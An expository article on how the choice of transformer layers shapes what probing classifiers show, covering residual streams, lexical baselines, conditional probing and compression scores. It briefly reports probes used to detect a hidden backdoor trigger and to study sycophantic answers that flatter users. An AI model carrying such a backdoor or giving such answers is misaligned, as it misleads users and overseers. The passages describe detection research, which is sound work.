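# How the choice of transformer layers changes what a probe appears to show

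## Probes, layers and what a probe can be fed

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors to find out what information those vectors contain. The language model is already trained and stays unchanged. Researchers run sentences through it, record the vectors it computes on the way to its output, and train the probe to use those vectors to predict a property that annotators have labelled, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain the property in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

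Probing developed in natural language processing between about 2015 and 2019, a period that Belinkov reviews in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists probes among the most common tools for analysing neural networks. A language model computes a new vector for each word at every layer, so anyone who builds a probe must choose which layers' vectors to give it, and that choice can change the conclusion.

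### What a transformer layer outputs

Modern language models are transformers. They handle text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up each token's vector in a table it learned during training. At this stage, "bat" has the same vector whether the sentence is about caves or sport.

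The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a layer as taking in a sequence of vectors and returning another of the same shape. Each layer has an attention block, which brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each vector separately. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may have lost its animal features after some layers.

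A token's vector is $h_0$ as it enters the first layer, $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_L$ after the last of $L$ layers. The static input embedding is $h_0$, or layer 0. The vectors $h_1$ to $h_L$ are contextual representations, and $h_L$ is the top layer. The first probing studies examined static word embeddings and recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Much of the early work on transformer layers used BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and a width of 768, so each token has 13 vectors, from $h_0$ to $h_{12}$, of 768 numbers each. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

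BERT's $h_0$ is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. It therefore holds a little information about where the token is, but none about the words around it. The context available to later layers also varies between models. BERT's attention covers tokens on both sides, while in GPT-style models each token's vector can draw context only from earlier tokens.

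### The residual stream

A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell$$

Here $u_\ell$ is the combined contribution of the two blocks in layer $\ell$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Information in it persists until a later layer removes it, so the outputs of neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. A probe on layer 8 receives the embedding plus eight updates, and a high score there does not show that layer 8 added the information the probe detects.

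The equation leaves out normalisation, a step that subtracts from a vector the mean of its elements, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. If $x$ is the vector entering a block and $F$ is the block, there are two common places to put it:

$$\text{after the addition: } \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{before the block: } x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

BERT normalises after each addition. Most later models, including GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA, normalise before each block, as Chen and Wei note in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026). The sum above is exact only for these later models, because each normalisation in BERT rescales everything added so far.

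The difference affects the norm (length) of the vectors. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variance of the vectors' elements during training in models of 1.5 billion parameters. The variance stayed roughly constant from layer to layer in models that normalise after each addition, but it came to grow exponentially with depth in models that normalise before each block. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 also normalise each block's output, which keeps the growth closer to linear. A probe on a single layer can adapt to long or short vectors, but a probe that combines layers may give those with long vectors more weight than intended.

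"Top layer" is ambiguous in models that normalise before each block. These models apply one more normalisation after the final layer (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025), so $h_L$ could mean the vector before or after it. A study of such a model should state which one it used.

### Training and scoring a probe

Researchers freeze the model's weights while they train the probe. Otherwise, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick point out in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), the model could rearrange its internal vectors to suit the probing task. The score would then reflect what the model can learn from the new labels as well as what it had already computed.

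The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b)$$

The vector $x$ is whatever input the designer chooses. The matrix $W$ has one row per label, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and the softmax turns $Wx + b$ into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed putting such a probe on every layer of a network. They observed that training the probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and that the probe measures only how well flat boundaries separate the labels. Other probes have one or more hidden layers between $x$ and the output, so they can also find curved boundaries.

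Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. Where one label is rare, accuracy flatters. If one word in twenty is a name, a probe that never outputs "name" is right 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

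The probe that never outputs "name" gets an F1 of zero. Even so, a score means little without a comparison. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a score of 87.8, which nobody can call high or low without a baseline. The score also depends on the probe and the dataset as much as on the model.

### Four inputs

For a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, the usual choices of $x$ are these:

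| What the probe receives | Formula | Dimension of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 alone | $x = h_0$ | 768 |
| One layer | $x = h_\ell$ | 768 |
| Concatenation of $k$ layers | $x = [h_{\ell_1}; h_{\ell_2}; \dots; h_{\ell_k}]$ | $768k$ (3,072 for four layers, 9,984 for all 13 vectors) |
| Learned weighted average | $x = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell h_\ell$ | 768 |

Concatenation joins vectors from different layers end to end, and studies differ in which layers they use. Devlin and colleagues joined the last four, whereas *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) joined layer 0 to the top layer, which gives 1,536 numbers. Other designs join the $k$ layers that scored best on their own.

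In the learned weighted average, also called a scalar mix or weighted sum, the layer weights $s_\ell$ come from a softmax over trained numbers $a_0, \dots, a_L$, so they are positive and sum to one. Another trained number, $\gamma$, scales the result. ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, introduced the technique. It is appealing because it uses all 13 vectors but adds only 14 parameters, which are trained together with the probe.

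For a linear probe, using one layer is a special case of using a weighted average of the layers, which is itself a special case of using all the layers concatenated. On the concatenation, the product $Wx$ splits into $W_0h_0 + W_1h_1 + \dots + W_Lh_L$, with a free matrix for each layer. The weighted average forces these matrices to be scaled copies of a single one, $W_\ell = \gamma s_\ell W$, and probing one layer sets all but one of them to zero. The concatenation can therefore fit the training data at least as well as any of the others, but it has 13 times as many weights per label and so more room to overfit.

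Devlin and colleagues froze BERT-base and tried all four kinds of input on one task, labelling names in news text. The F1 score ranged from 91.0 with the embeddings to 96.1 with the last four layers joined. Their classifier was a two-layer recurrent network, which can combine neighbouring tokens, so even the 91.0 partly reflects context.

### What people conclude from the scores

The most modest conclusion is that a probe can read the property out of the model. Any input that yields a good score supports this, and a wider input makes a good score more likely. A poor score applies only to the input tested, so a probe that does badly on the top layer leaves open whether layer 6 would have worked. Readability is enough for detecting something, and it hardly matters whether another layer would work as well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a model with a hidden backdoor, a harmful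 behaviour that a certain trigger sets off. A linear detector using the vectors of a single layer distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, where chance is 50%.

A claim that context adds information about a property is based on the difference between a probe's score on contextual representations and the lexical baseline, which is the same probe's score on static embeddings. The meaning of this difference depends on whether the contextual input includes $h_0$. An average over all layers includes it, as does a concatenation that starts from layer 0, so the probe still has the information carried by the word alone. The top layer by itself may have lost some of that information, and the difference then combines what context added with what the model discarded.

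Testing a claim about depth, such as that word classes are encoded lower in a model than the links between pronouns and names, requires an input that varies by layer. A single score from a probe trained on all layers concatenated doesn't show which layers hold the information. Researchers have probed each layer separately, inspected trained layer weights and added layers one at a time. These procedures measure different things, so their results may not agree.

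The choice of layers also affects claims that one model encodes a property better than another. Even the same recipe can treat two models differently, because models differ in depth and width. Joining the last four layers uses a third of BERT-base's layers and gives the probe 3,072 numbers. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers of width 1,024, it uses a sixth of the layers and gives the probe 4,096 numbers. The models' ranking can also change with the recipe. In the results of Tenney and colleagues, BERT-base has the higher average score when the probe receives layer 0 joined to the top layer, but BERT-large has the higher average score when the probe receives the learned weighted average of the layers.

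### Extraction, presence and use

*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) describes probing as a measure of recoverability, meaning whether an observer fitted to the vectors can extract a property from them.

A probe can score low even when the information is present. With its weights fixed, a transformer computes every later vector from the layer-0 vectors of the whole sentence, so no layer can hold more information about the sentence than those vectors jointly held. Later layers can move information between tokens and put it into a form that is easier to read, and a probe's score depends on that form. Belinkov reports an argument that the most complex probe available should be used to estimate the total information, but a complex probe may simply memorise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score from the real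 one. This correction can reverse the ranking of two representations.

A high score does not show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use, and the residual stream makes such leftovers common. To test for use, researchers have to intervene, for instance by deleting the direction the probe relies on from the vectors and checking whether the model's output changes. Even if the output stays the same, the model may still use the information, because it may hold it elsewhere too.

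### The edge probing tasks

Many of the experiments on layers use edge probing, a test suite that Tenney and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each example is a sentence with one or two marked spans, and the probe must label the span or the relation between the two. In the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand," the correct label for "brand" is noun, and for "Disney" it is organisation. When "Disney" and "it" are both marked, the label records whether they refer to the same thing, which they do here.

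There are eight kinds of task. Three need a single span: part-of-speech tagging, constituent labelling (is this stretch of words a noun phrase or a verb phrase?) and entity labelling. The other five need two:

- dependency labelling, which gives the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on;
- semantic role labelling, which asks who did what to whom;
- semantic proto-roles, which are finer attributes, such as whether the one who acts is aware of doing so;
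- coreference, as with "Disney" and "it";
- relation classification, for example whether one marked thing caused the other.

The probe is somewhat larger than a linear one. It pools the vectors inside each span into one, joins the results if there are two spans, and passes them through a small network with a hidden layer. It receives no vectors from outside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come from the contextual representations. With layer 0 as input, the probe has only the words "Disney" and "it". The score is F1, pooled over all labels. Because the spans are already marked, these scores are not comparable with those of systems that have to find the spans themselves.

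## Static input embeddings as the baseline

A probe can score well on a contextual layer without using any context. "The" is almost always a determiner and "Disney" usually names an organisation, so a probe can often predict the label from the word alone. This is possible because the word can still be decoded from contextual vectors for some layers above the input. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identified the input token from its vector with high accuracy in the earliest layers. Researchers therefore compare a contextual layer's score with a lexical baseline, which is the score of a probe given only the words without their context.

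Tenney and colleagues measured this baseline for every model and task in the edge probing suite. One of the models, ELMo, has a layer 0 that builds each word's vector from its letters, and two contextual layers above it. The probe's F1 score for part-of-speech tagging was 90.4 with layer 0 alone and 96.7 with all three layers.

### Points gained and errors removed

An increase of 6.3 points sounds small, but the lexical baseline left only 9.6 points to gain. Context removed 66% of the remaining error:

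$$\text{error reduction} = \frac{F_{\text{context}} - F_{\text{lexical}}}{100 - F_{\text{lexical}}} = \frac{96.7 - 90.4}{100 - 90.4} \approx 0.66$$

The two measures rank the tasks differently. These are ELMo's results in order of points gained (some gains differ by 0.1 from the rounded scores):

| Task | Layer 0 | Full ELMo | Points gained | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation classification | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |
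| Semantic role labelling | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 | 62% |
| Constituent labelling | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% |
| Dependency labelling | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% |
| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% |
| Entity labelling | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% |

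Part-of-speech tagging ranks sixth by points and second by error reduction. Points measure how many more labels the probe gets right overall. Error reduction measures how well the model resolves cases that the word alone leaves ambiguous, such as whether "brand" is a noun or a verb. The points alone therefore understate how much information about word classes ELMo's contextual layers hold.

The choice of measure matters less when two baselines are about equal. In semantic role labelling, the probe on layer 0 scored 73.6 on core roles (who acts and who is acted on) and 75.4 on the others, such as purpose and cause. Context added 19.0 points for core roles and 8.8 for the others. By either measure, context helps much more with core roles, which are closely tied to syntax.

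Relation classification is a semantic task, yet it has the largest gain in points, so it looks like an exception to the pattern that context helps most with syntax. Tenney and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the weak baseline and partly to other words in the sentence that reveal the relation. If the marked words are "burst" and "pressure", for example, the word "caused" elsewhere in the sentence nearly determines the answer, but a probe on layer 0 never receives it. Adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to the static vectors captured more than 70% of ELMo's gain, so most of the gain came from information about which other words were present.

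Error reduction has a weakness of its own, which is that it treats 100 as attainable. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more general version:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score possible from some simple input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The ceiling is below 100 where annotators made mistakes or the text doesn't determine the label, so error reduction understates how much the model recovered. But ceilings are hard to estimate for natural language, and Garg mostly uses a perfect score as the ceiling when applying the formula to language models.

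### Whose static vectors?

The size of the gain also depends on which static vectors serve as the baseline. Besides ELMo, Tenney and colleagues tested CoVe, a recurrent network trained to translate English into German. CoVe takes its input from GloVe, a table of static word vectors learned from 840 billion tokens of web text, so GloVe was its baseline. On constituent labelling, CoVe gained 25.4 points over GloVe, from 56.1 to 81.6, while ELMo gained only 15.4 over its own character layer, from 69.1 to 84.6.

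CoVe shows a larger gain from context than ELMo, but ELMo has the higher score. ELMo's gain is smaller because its baseline, layer 0, is much better than GloVe, the baseline for CoVe. GloVe has one vector per whole word, whereas ELMo's layer 0 works from letters and can pick up endings such as "-ing" and "-ly", which may be why it does well on constituents. Measured against GloVe, ELMo's gain would have been 28.5 points instead of 15.4. The larger figure is what the whole of ELMo adds to off-the-shelf vectors, and the smaller is what its upper layers add to its own input.

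Averaged over all tasks, CoVe scored 78.1 and ELMo scored 84.4. The static vectors already accounted for the entire difference of 6.3 points, since their baseline scores were 69.1 and 75.4. Adding the contextual layers raised the scores by similar amounts, 9.0 points for CoVe and 9.1 for ELMo. ELMo's layers had less room for improvement, however, so the similar gains don't show that the two models use context equally well. ELMo's layers removed 37% of the remaining error, while CoVe's removed 29%.

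"Lexical" information also includes more in some tasks than in others. The probe receives a single word for part-of-speech tagging, but every word inside the marked span for constituent labelling, so in "is a global brand" the word "is" already suggests a verb phrase. In that task, the gain over layer 0 measures what the model adds to an unordered set of words.

### Neighbouring words and random weights

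A gain over the lexical baseline could come from nearby words or distant ones. To separate the two, Tenney and colleagues added a small convolutional layer that combined each word's static ELMo vector with those of its neighbours before passing the result to the probe. With one neighbour on each side, the layer closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, averaged over the tasks. With two, it closed 79%.

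On constituents, the version with two neighbours matched full ELMo, so nearly all of the 15.4 points may reflect local information. That version fell further behind full ELMo on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles. In dependency labelling, full ELMo's F1 was only 7 points lower for words eight tokens apart than for adjacent words, while the scores of the neighbour-window models dropped quickly with distance.

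The comparison favours the window, which was trained on each task's labels while ELMo's layers stayed frozen. The 72% result shows that one neighbour on each side is enough to produce most of the gain, but ELMo's vectors may contain other information too.

Another control tests whether the gain requires a trained model. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's design and its trained layer 0 but replaced every weight above that layer with random orthonormal matrices. A square matrix of this kind rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so it scrambles information without destroying it. The resulting network hasn't learned how words combine, but it still passes information between words, and a trained probe can use some of that information. This network scored significantly above the lexical baseline. ELMo's learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full improvement, so mixing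 information between words without training could account for up to 30%.

A score from layer 0, the embedding layer, is also not a purely lexical baseline if the probe can carry information between tokens, as the recurrent classifier that Devlin and colleagues used on BERT can. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used vectors from Qwen3.8 27B to predict how strongly audiobook readers had stressed each word, on three levels. A linear probe was right on 62.9% of words with the embedding layer and 66.7% with the best contextual layer. A recurrent classifier got 66.5% and 67.8%, and it still got 66.6% when the model's vectors were replaced with one fixed random vector for each word. The classifier was learning to use context by itself, which reduced the contextual layer's advantage from 3.8 points to 1.3.

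### Conditional probing

Subtracting the static-embedding baseline from a layer's probe score can understate what the layer adds from context, because the layer may have discarded information about the word itself. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical representation that encodes part of speech only for words whose form doesn't determine it. Such words are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would do worse than one on static embeddings. The difference would be negative even though the representation holds exactly the information that context is supposed to supply.

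Their remedy is to give the probe the baseline vector both times. Let $B$ be the static embedding, $\phi(X)$ the contextual vector of the layer under study, and $\mathrm{Perf}$ the probe's performance on test data:

$$\text{ordinary comparison: } \mathrm{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

$$\text{conditional probing: } \mathrm{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

In conditional probing, the first probe receives the static embedding $B$ joined end to end with the layer's vector. The second receives $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, which keeps the inputs the same size but carries no information. Because both probes receive $B$, comparing their performance measures only what the layer adds to $B$.

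Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits. They define the uncertainty that remains about a label $Y$ once a probe has received a representation $R$ as

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[r](y)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the chosen family of probes, for instance all linear ones, and $f[r](y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label. The formula takes the best probe in the family and averages its surprise at the correct labels. Conditional probing then estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$, which is the drop in uncertainty when the layer joins the baseline. In theory this can't be negative, since a probe can always ignore the extra vector. With limited training data, an estimate still might be.

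Conditional probing changed one of the findings about depth. In ELMo, the ordinary comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the difference. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers. After conditioning on layer 0, it lasted much deeper into the network. The later layers lost the part that the word alone supplies. For entity labels and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across RoBERTa's layers.

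In one setup for BERT and GPT, Tenney and colleagues gave the probe layer 0 concatenated with the top layer, which is close to conditional probing. Subtracting the lexical baseline's score from the probe's score on this input shows how much the top layer adds.

Conditional gains are still awkward to compare across datasets. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated scientific studies and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. On noisier test data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The most that any linear probe could have gained from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model recovered about 95% of what was available in both cases, so the lower gain is not evidence that its representation got worse.

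### Static vectors distilled from contextual ones

A word's vector can come from a contextual layer and still carry no information about the particular sentence the word appears in. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) built such vectors in two ways. They either ran the word through the model alone, or collected many sentences containing the word, recorded its vector in each at a chosen layer, and averaged those vectors. If the tokenizer had split the word, they first averaged over its pieces. The result is a lookup table with one vector per word, like GloVe.

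The tables were tested by correlating their similarity rankings of word pairs with human judgements. Averaging a word's vectors over sentences worked much better than running the model on the word alone, an input that probably never appeared in its training. On SimLex-999, a standard set of word pairs, GloVe reached a correlation of 0.37 and the older Word2Vec vectors 0.44. Vectors from the 24-layer BERT, averaged over a million sentences, reached 0.52.

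The best layer depended on how many sentences went into the average. For the same model and word pairs, it was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences, layer 6 with 500,000 and layer 15 with a million. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to later layers varying more from one sentence to the next, which takes more examples to average out.

A distilled vector differs from layer 0 because the model has already processed the word. Layer 0 represents "unhappiness" as three unrelated fragments, which later layers can combine. Because a distilled vector is an average, it also reflects the contexts in which the word usually appears. If "brand" is mostly a noun in the sampled sentences, its vector will be closer to the noun sense. A probe's gain over layer 0 counts all of this as context. Its gain over a distilled vector from the same layer should be smaller and come closer to isolating what the particular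 sentence contributes. The difference between the two gains probably varies by model. In the 12-layer RoBERTa, layer 0 gave the best static vectors on all four sets of word pairs.

*Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) describes a way to train static word vectors and suggests using them to gauge how much lexical information contextual vectors carry. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compares three ways of building static vectors at every layer of ten language models: running the word alone, placing it in a fixed question, and averaging over sentences.

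Static vectors may be useful baselines even though they explain little of the variance in contextual vectors. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that the best single vector for a word explains on average less than 5% of the variance in its contextual vectors, in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. But this variance includes differences that are irrelevant to the label being probed. A probe for parts of speech needs only a few directions, and a word's values along them may hardly change from one sentence to another.

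### Baselines in recent studies of large language models

The lexical baseline is still useful for much larger models. In their study of spoken emphasis, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tried a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent label in the training data. It was right on 62.0% of words, almost as many as the linear probe on Qwen's embedding layer. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) probed Llama-3.2-3B for which of ten emotions a short description expressed. The last column below gives layer 0's advantage over chance, or over always choosing the most common label, as a share of the best layer's advantage.

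| Task | Chance or commonest label | Layer 0 | Best layer | Share reached by layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis, three levels | 48.0% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 80% |
| Emphasis, two levels | 52.0% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 96% |
| Ten emotions | 10.0% | 54.5% | 63.6% | 83% |

To probe for a property of a whole text, a researcher must also choose which tokens' vectors to use. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B to detect abstract concepts such as ambition and envy. The layer-0 probe on the last token's vector was right about half the time, which is chance. This is a very weak baseline, because one final word or full stop reveals little about a passage. Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on the average of all the tokens' vectors, which gives a fairer baseline because at layer 0 it reflects every word in the text.

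The average of layer-0 vectors works much like a bag of words, a list of which words occur in a text without their order. A linear probe with weights $W$ computes

$$W \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{0,i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W h_{0,i}$$

so each of the $n$ tokens gets a score by itself and the probe averages the scores. Bollepally and colleagues also trained a classifier on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts. It reached 54.6%, against 54.5% for layer 0.

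Many recent studies report only a text classifier of this kind. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest such baseline. The margin was small in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of answers that flatter or give in to the user. The AUROC of TF-IDF was 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe's for Gemma 3 12B, and 0.03 to 0.08 below it for Llama 3.1 8B.

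A probe that beats TF-IDF is weaker evidence that a model represents context than one that beats layer 0. A TF-IDF classifier learns only from the words in its training texts, whereas a model's embeddings also reflect which words are alike. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), probes on neural representations reached an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF. The paper attributes the difference to combinations such as "not bad". Some of it could equally come from better representations of single words, and a layer-0 probe would have shown whether it did. The same paper's TF-IDF score for toxic language rose from 0.836 to 0.904 as the number of labelled examples grew from 500 to about 5,000, so a TF-IDF baseline can be low simply because it had too little training data.

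Garg went back to four well-known probing studies and computed what the input text alone could predict. The results were mixed:

- **Places.** Probes on Llama-2 predict the coordinates of named places. Short letter sequences from the names alone explain 61% of the variance for places around the world, but the probes recover most of what remains. For places in New York City, the text explains 33% and the probes 22% to 36%, so the probes give no evidence of a map of the city.
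- **Othello.** A small transformer trained on Othello moves appeared to represent the board. A linear probe for black, white or empty squares has an accuracy of 0.74, which is below the 0.80 that comes from knowing who placed each disc and ignoring all flips. When the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the probe reaches 0.99 against a floor of 0.81.
- **User attributes.** Probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier on the words of the conversation gets 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-play, written to reveal these attributes.

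The fourth study was about whether models represent the truth of a statement. On comparisons of numbers, the text classifier's accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99, so the probes could barely improve on it. Garg then trained the classifier on those comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation, where the wording no longer helped. Its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97.

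Changing the test data in this way can be more informative than subtracting a baseline from a score on ordinary data. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that identify the capabilities a request calls for, using requests with misleading wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time and the text classifiers about 62%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis held the word constant. For 948 words that readers stressed in some sentences but not others, they measured how well each probe distinguished a word's stressed occurrences from its unstressed ones. The embedding-layer probe averaged an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, and the contextual-layer probe averaged 0.69.

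## Probing one layer at a time

The simplest way to study depth is to give the probe one layer. Many studies use only the top layer because every model has one, software often returns it by default, and always using it keeps researchers from picking whichever layer scores highest. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, describe this as standard practice and find that it often lowers accuracy.

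A language model predicts the next token from the top-layer vector of the current one, as *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) explains. Training therefore pushes that vector towards whatever helps with the prediction, whereas middle layers only have to produce vectors that later layers can use. At the top layer, whether the current word is a noun or a verb may matter less and may be harder to read with a probe.

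### How compression works

Accuracy is a poor way to compare layers when most of them score well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a part-of-speech probe on each of ELMo's two contextual layers several times, changing only the random seed. The first layer had the higher accuracy with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%), and the second layer did with another (97.48% to 97.38%).

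They proposed scoring probes by compression instead. Imagine that two people have the same $n$ vectors, but only one of them, the sender, has the labels. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible:

1. Without a probe, a label from a set of $K$ costs $\log_2 K$ bits. The sender uses this uniform code for a small first portion of the data.
2. Both people now have the same labelled examples, so they can train identical probes on them.
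3. The sender encodes the next portion with the probe's probabilities. If the probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident mistake.
4. Both people retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until no labels remain.

If the portions end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total cost is

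$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j), \qquad \text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

Researchers train a series of probes on growing portions of the data and add up their losses, without actually transmitting anything. Voita and Titov used portions ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling up to 100%.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of four kinds, so the uniform code takes 2,000 bits. The first 100 labels take 200 bits. A probe trained on those encodes the next 300 at 1 bit per label, and a probe trained on all 400 encodes the last 600 at half a bit per label. The total is 800 bits, a compression of 2.5. On another layer, the first probe might use 1.6 bits per label and the second still half a bit. The final probes on the two layers are equally good, but compression drops to 2.04 on the other layer because the probe needed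 more examples to learn from its vectors.

Under this measure, labels that a probe has to memorise take more bits to send. Voita and Titov gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. On ELMo's layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173.

Compression also has limits, because the best layer can depend on the code used. Voita and Titov tried a second version, the variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and found that the two versions largely agree. For entity labels in ELMo, however, the variational code gives compression of 19.3 for the first contextual layer and 17.7 for the second, while the step-by-step code gives nearly equal values of 19.8 and 19.9.

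Compression values are also hard to compare between tasks, because the uniform code ignores how common each label is. If 90% of the examples in a two-label task are negative, a sender who ignores the vectors and uses only the label frequencies needs 0.47 bits per label, which is already a compression of 2.1.

### Three models with twelve layers each

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) used compression to compare BERT with two of its successors, XLNet and ELECTRA. They probed each layer separately because differences in norm between layers can distort learned layer weights. All three models have 12 layers of width 768, but their training tasks differ. BERT fills in hidden tokens, XLNet predicts tokens one at a time in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA detects which tokens another model has replaced.

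These are the compression scores for dependency labels at every second layer:

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.99 | 9.49 | 12.75 | 14.45 | **15.25** | 13.17 | 11.06 |
| XLNet | 5.01 | 11.37 | 13.98 | **14.13** | 13.30 | 11.63 | 7.26 |
| ELECTRA | 6.35 | 10.71 | 11.75 | 14.42 | **16.15** | 15.76 | 13.62 |

There are 49 dependency labels, so the uniform code uses 5.6 bits per label. BERT's best layer brings that down to 0.37 bits and its top layer to 0.51.

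XLNet scores 7% below BERT when each model is probed at its best layer, and 34% below when each is probed at its top layer. The gap between XLNet and ELECTRA grows from 13% to 47%. Probing only the top layers would suggest that XLNet encodes dependencies far worse than the other models, but most of the difference comes from how sharply each model's scores fall after the peak.

Fixing a different layer wouldn't make the comparison neutral, because the choice of layer determines whether XLNet ranks first or last. Of the three models, it scores highest at every layer from 1 to 5 and lowest at every layer from 6 to 12.

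The other tasks follow a similar pattern. Each cell below gives the best score, its layer in brackets, and then the top-layer score:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 16.87 (9), 15.64 | 15.46 (4), 10.84 | 16.88 (6), 14.10 |
| Semantic roles | 13.94 (7), 11.46 | 13.32 (4), 8.40 | 14.44 (7), 12.47 |
| Coreference | 4.58 (9), 4.09 | 3.97 (9), 2.82 | 5.88 (10), 4.76 |
| Relations | 3.04 (9), 2.57 | 2.97 (10), 2.33 | 3.37 (8), 2.57 |

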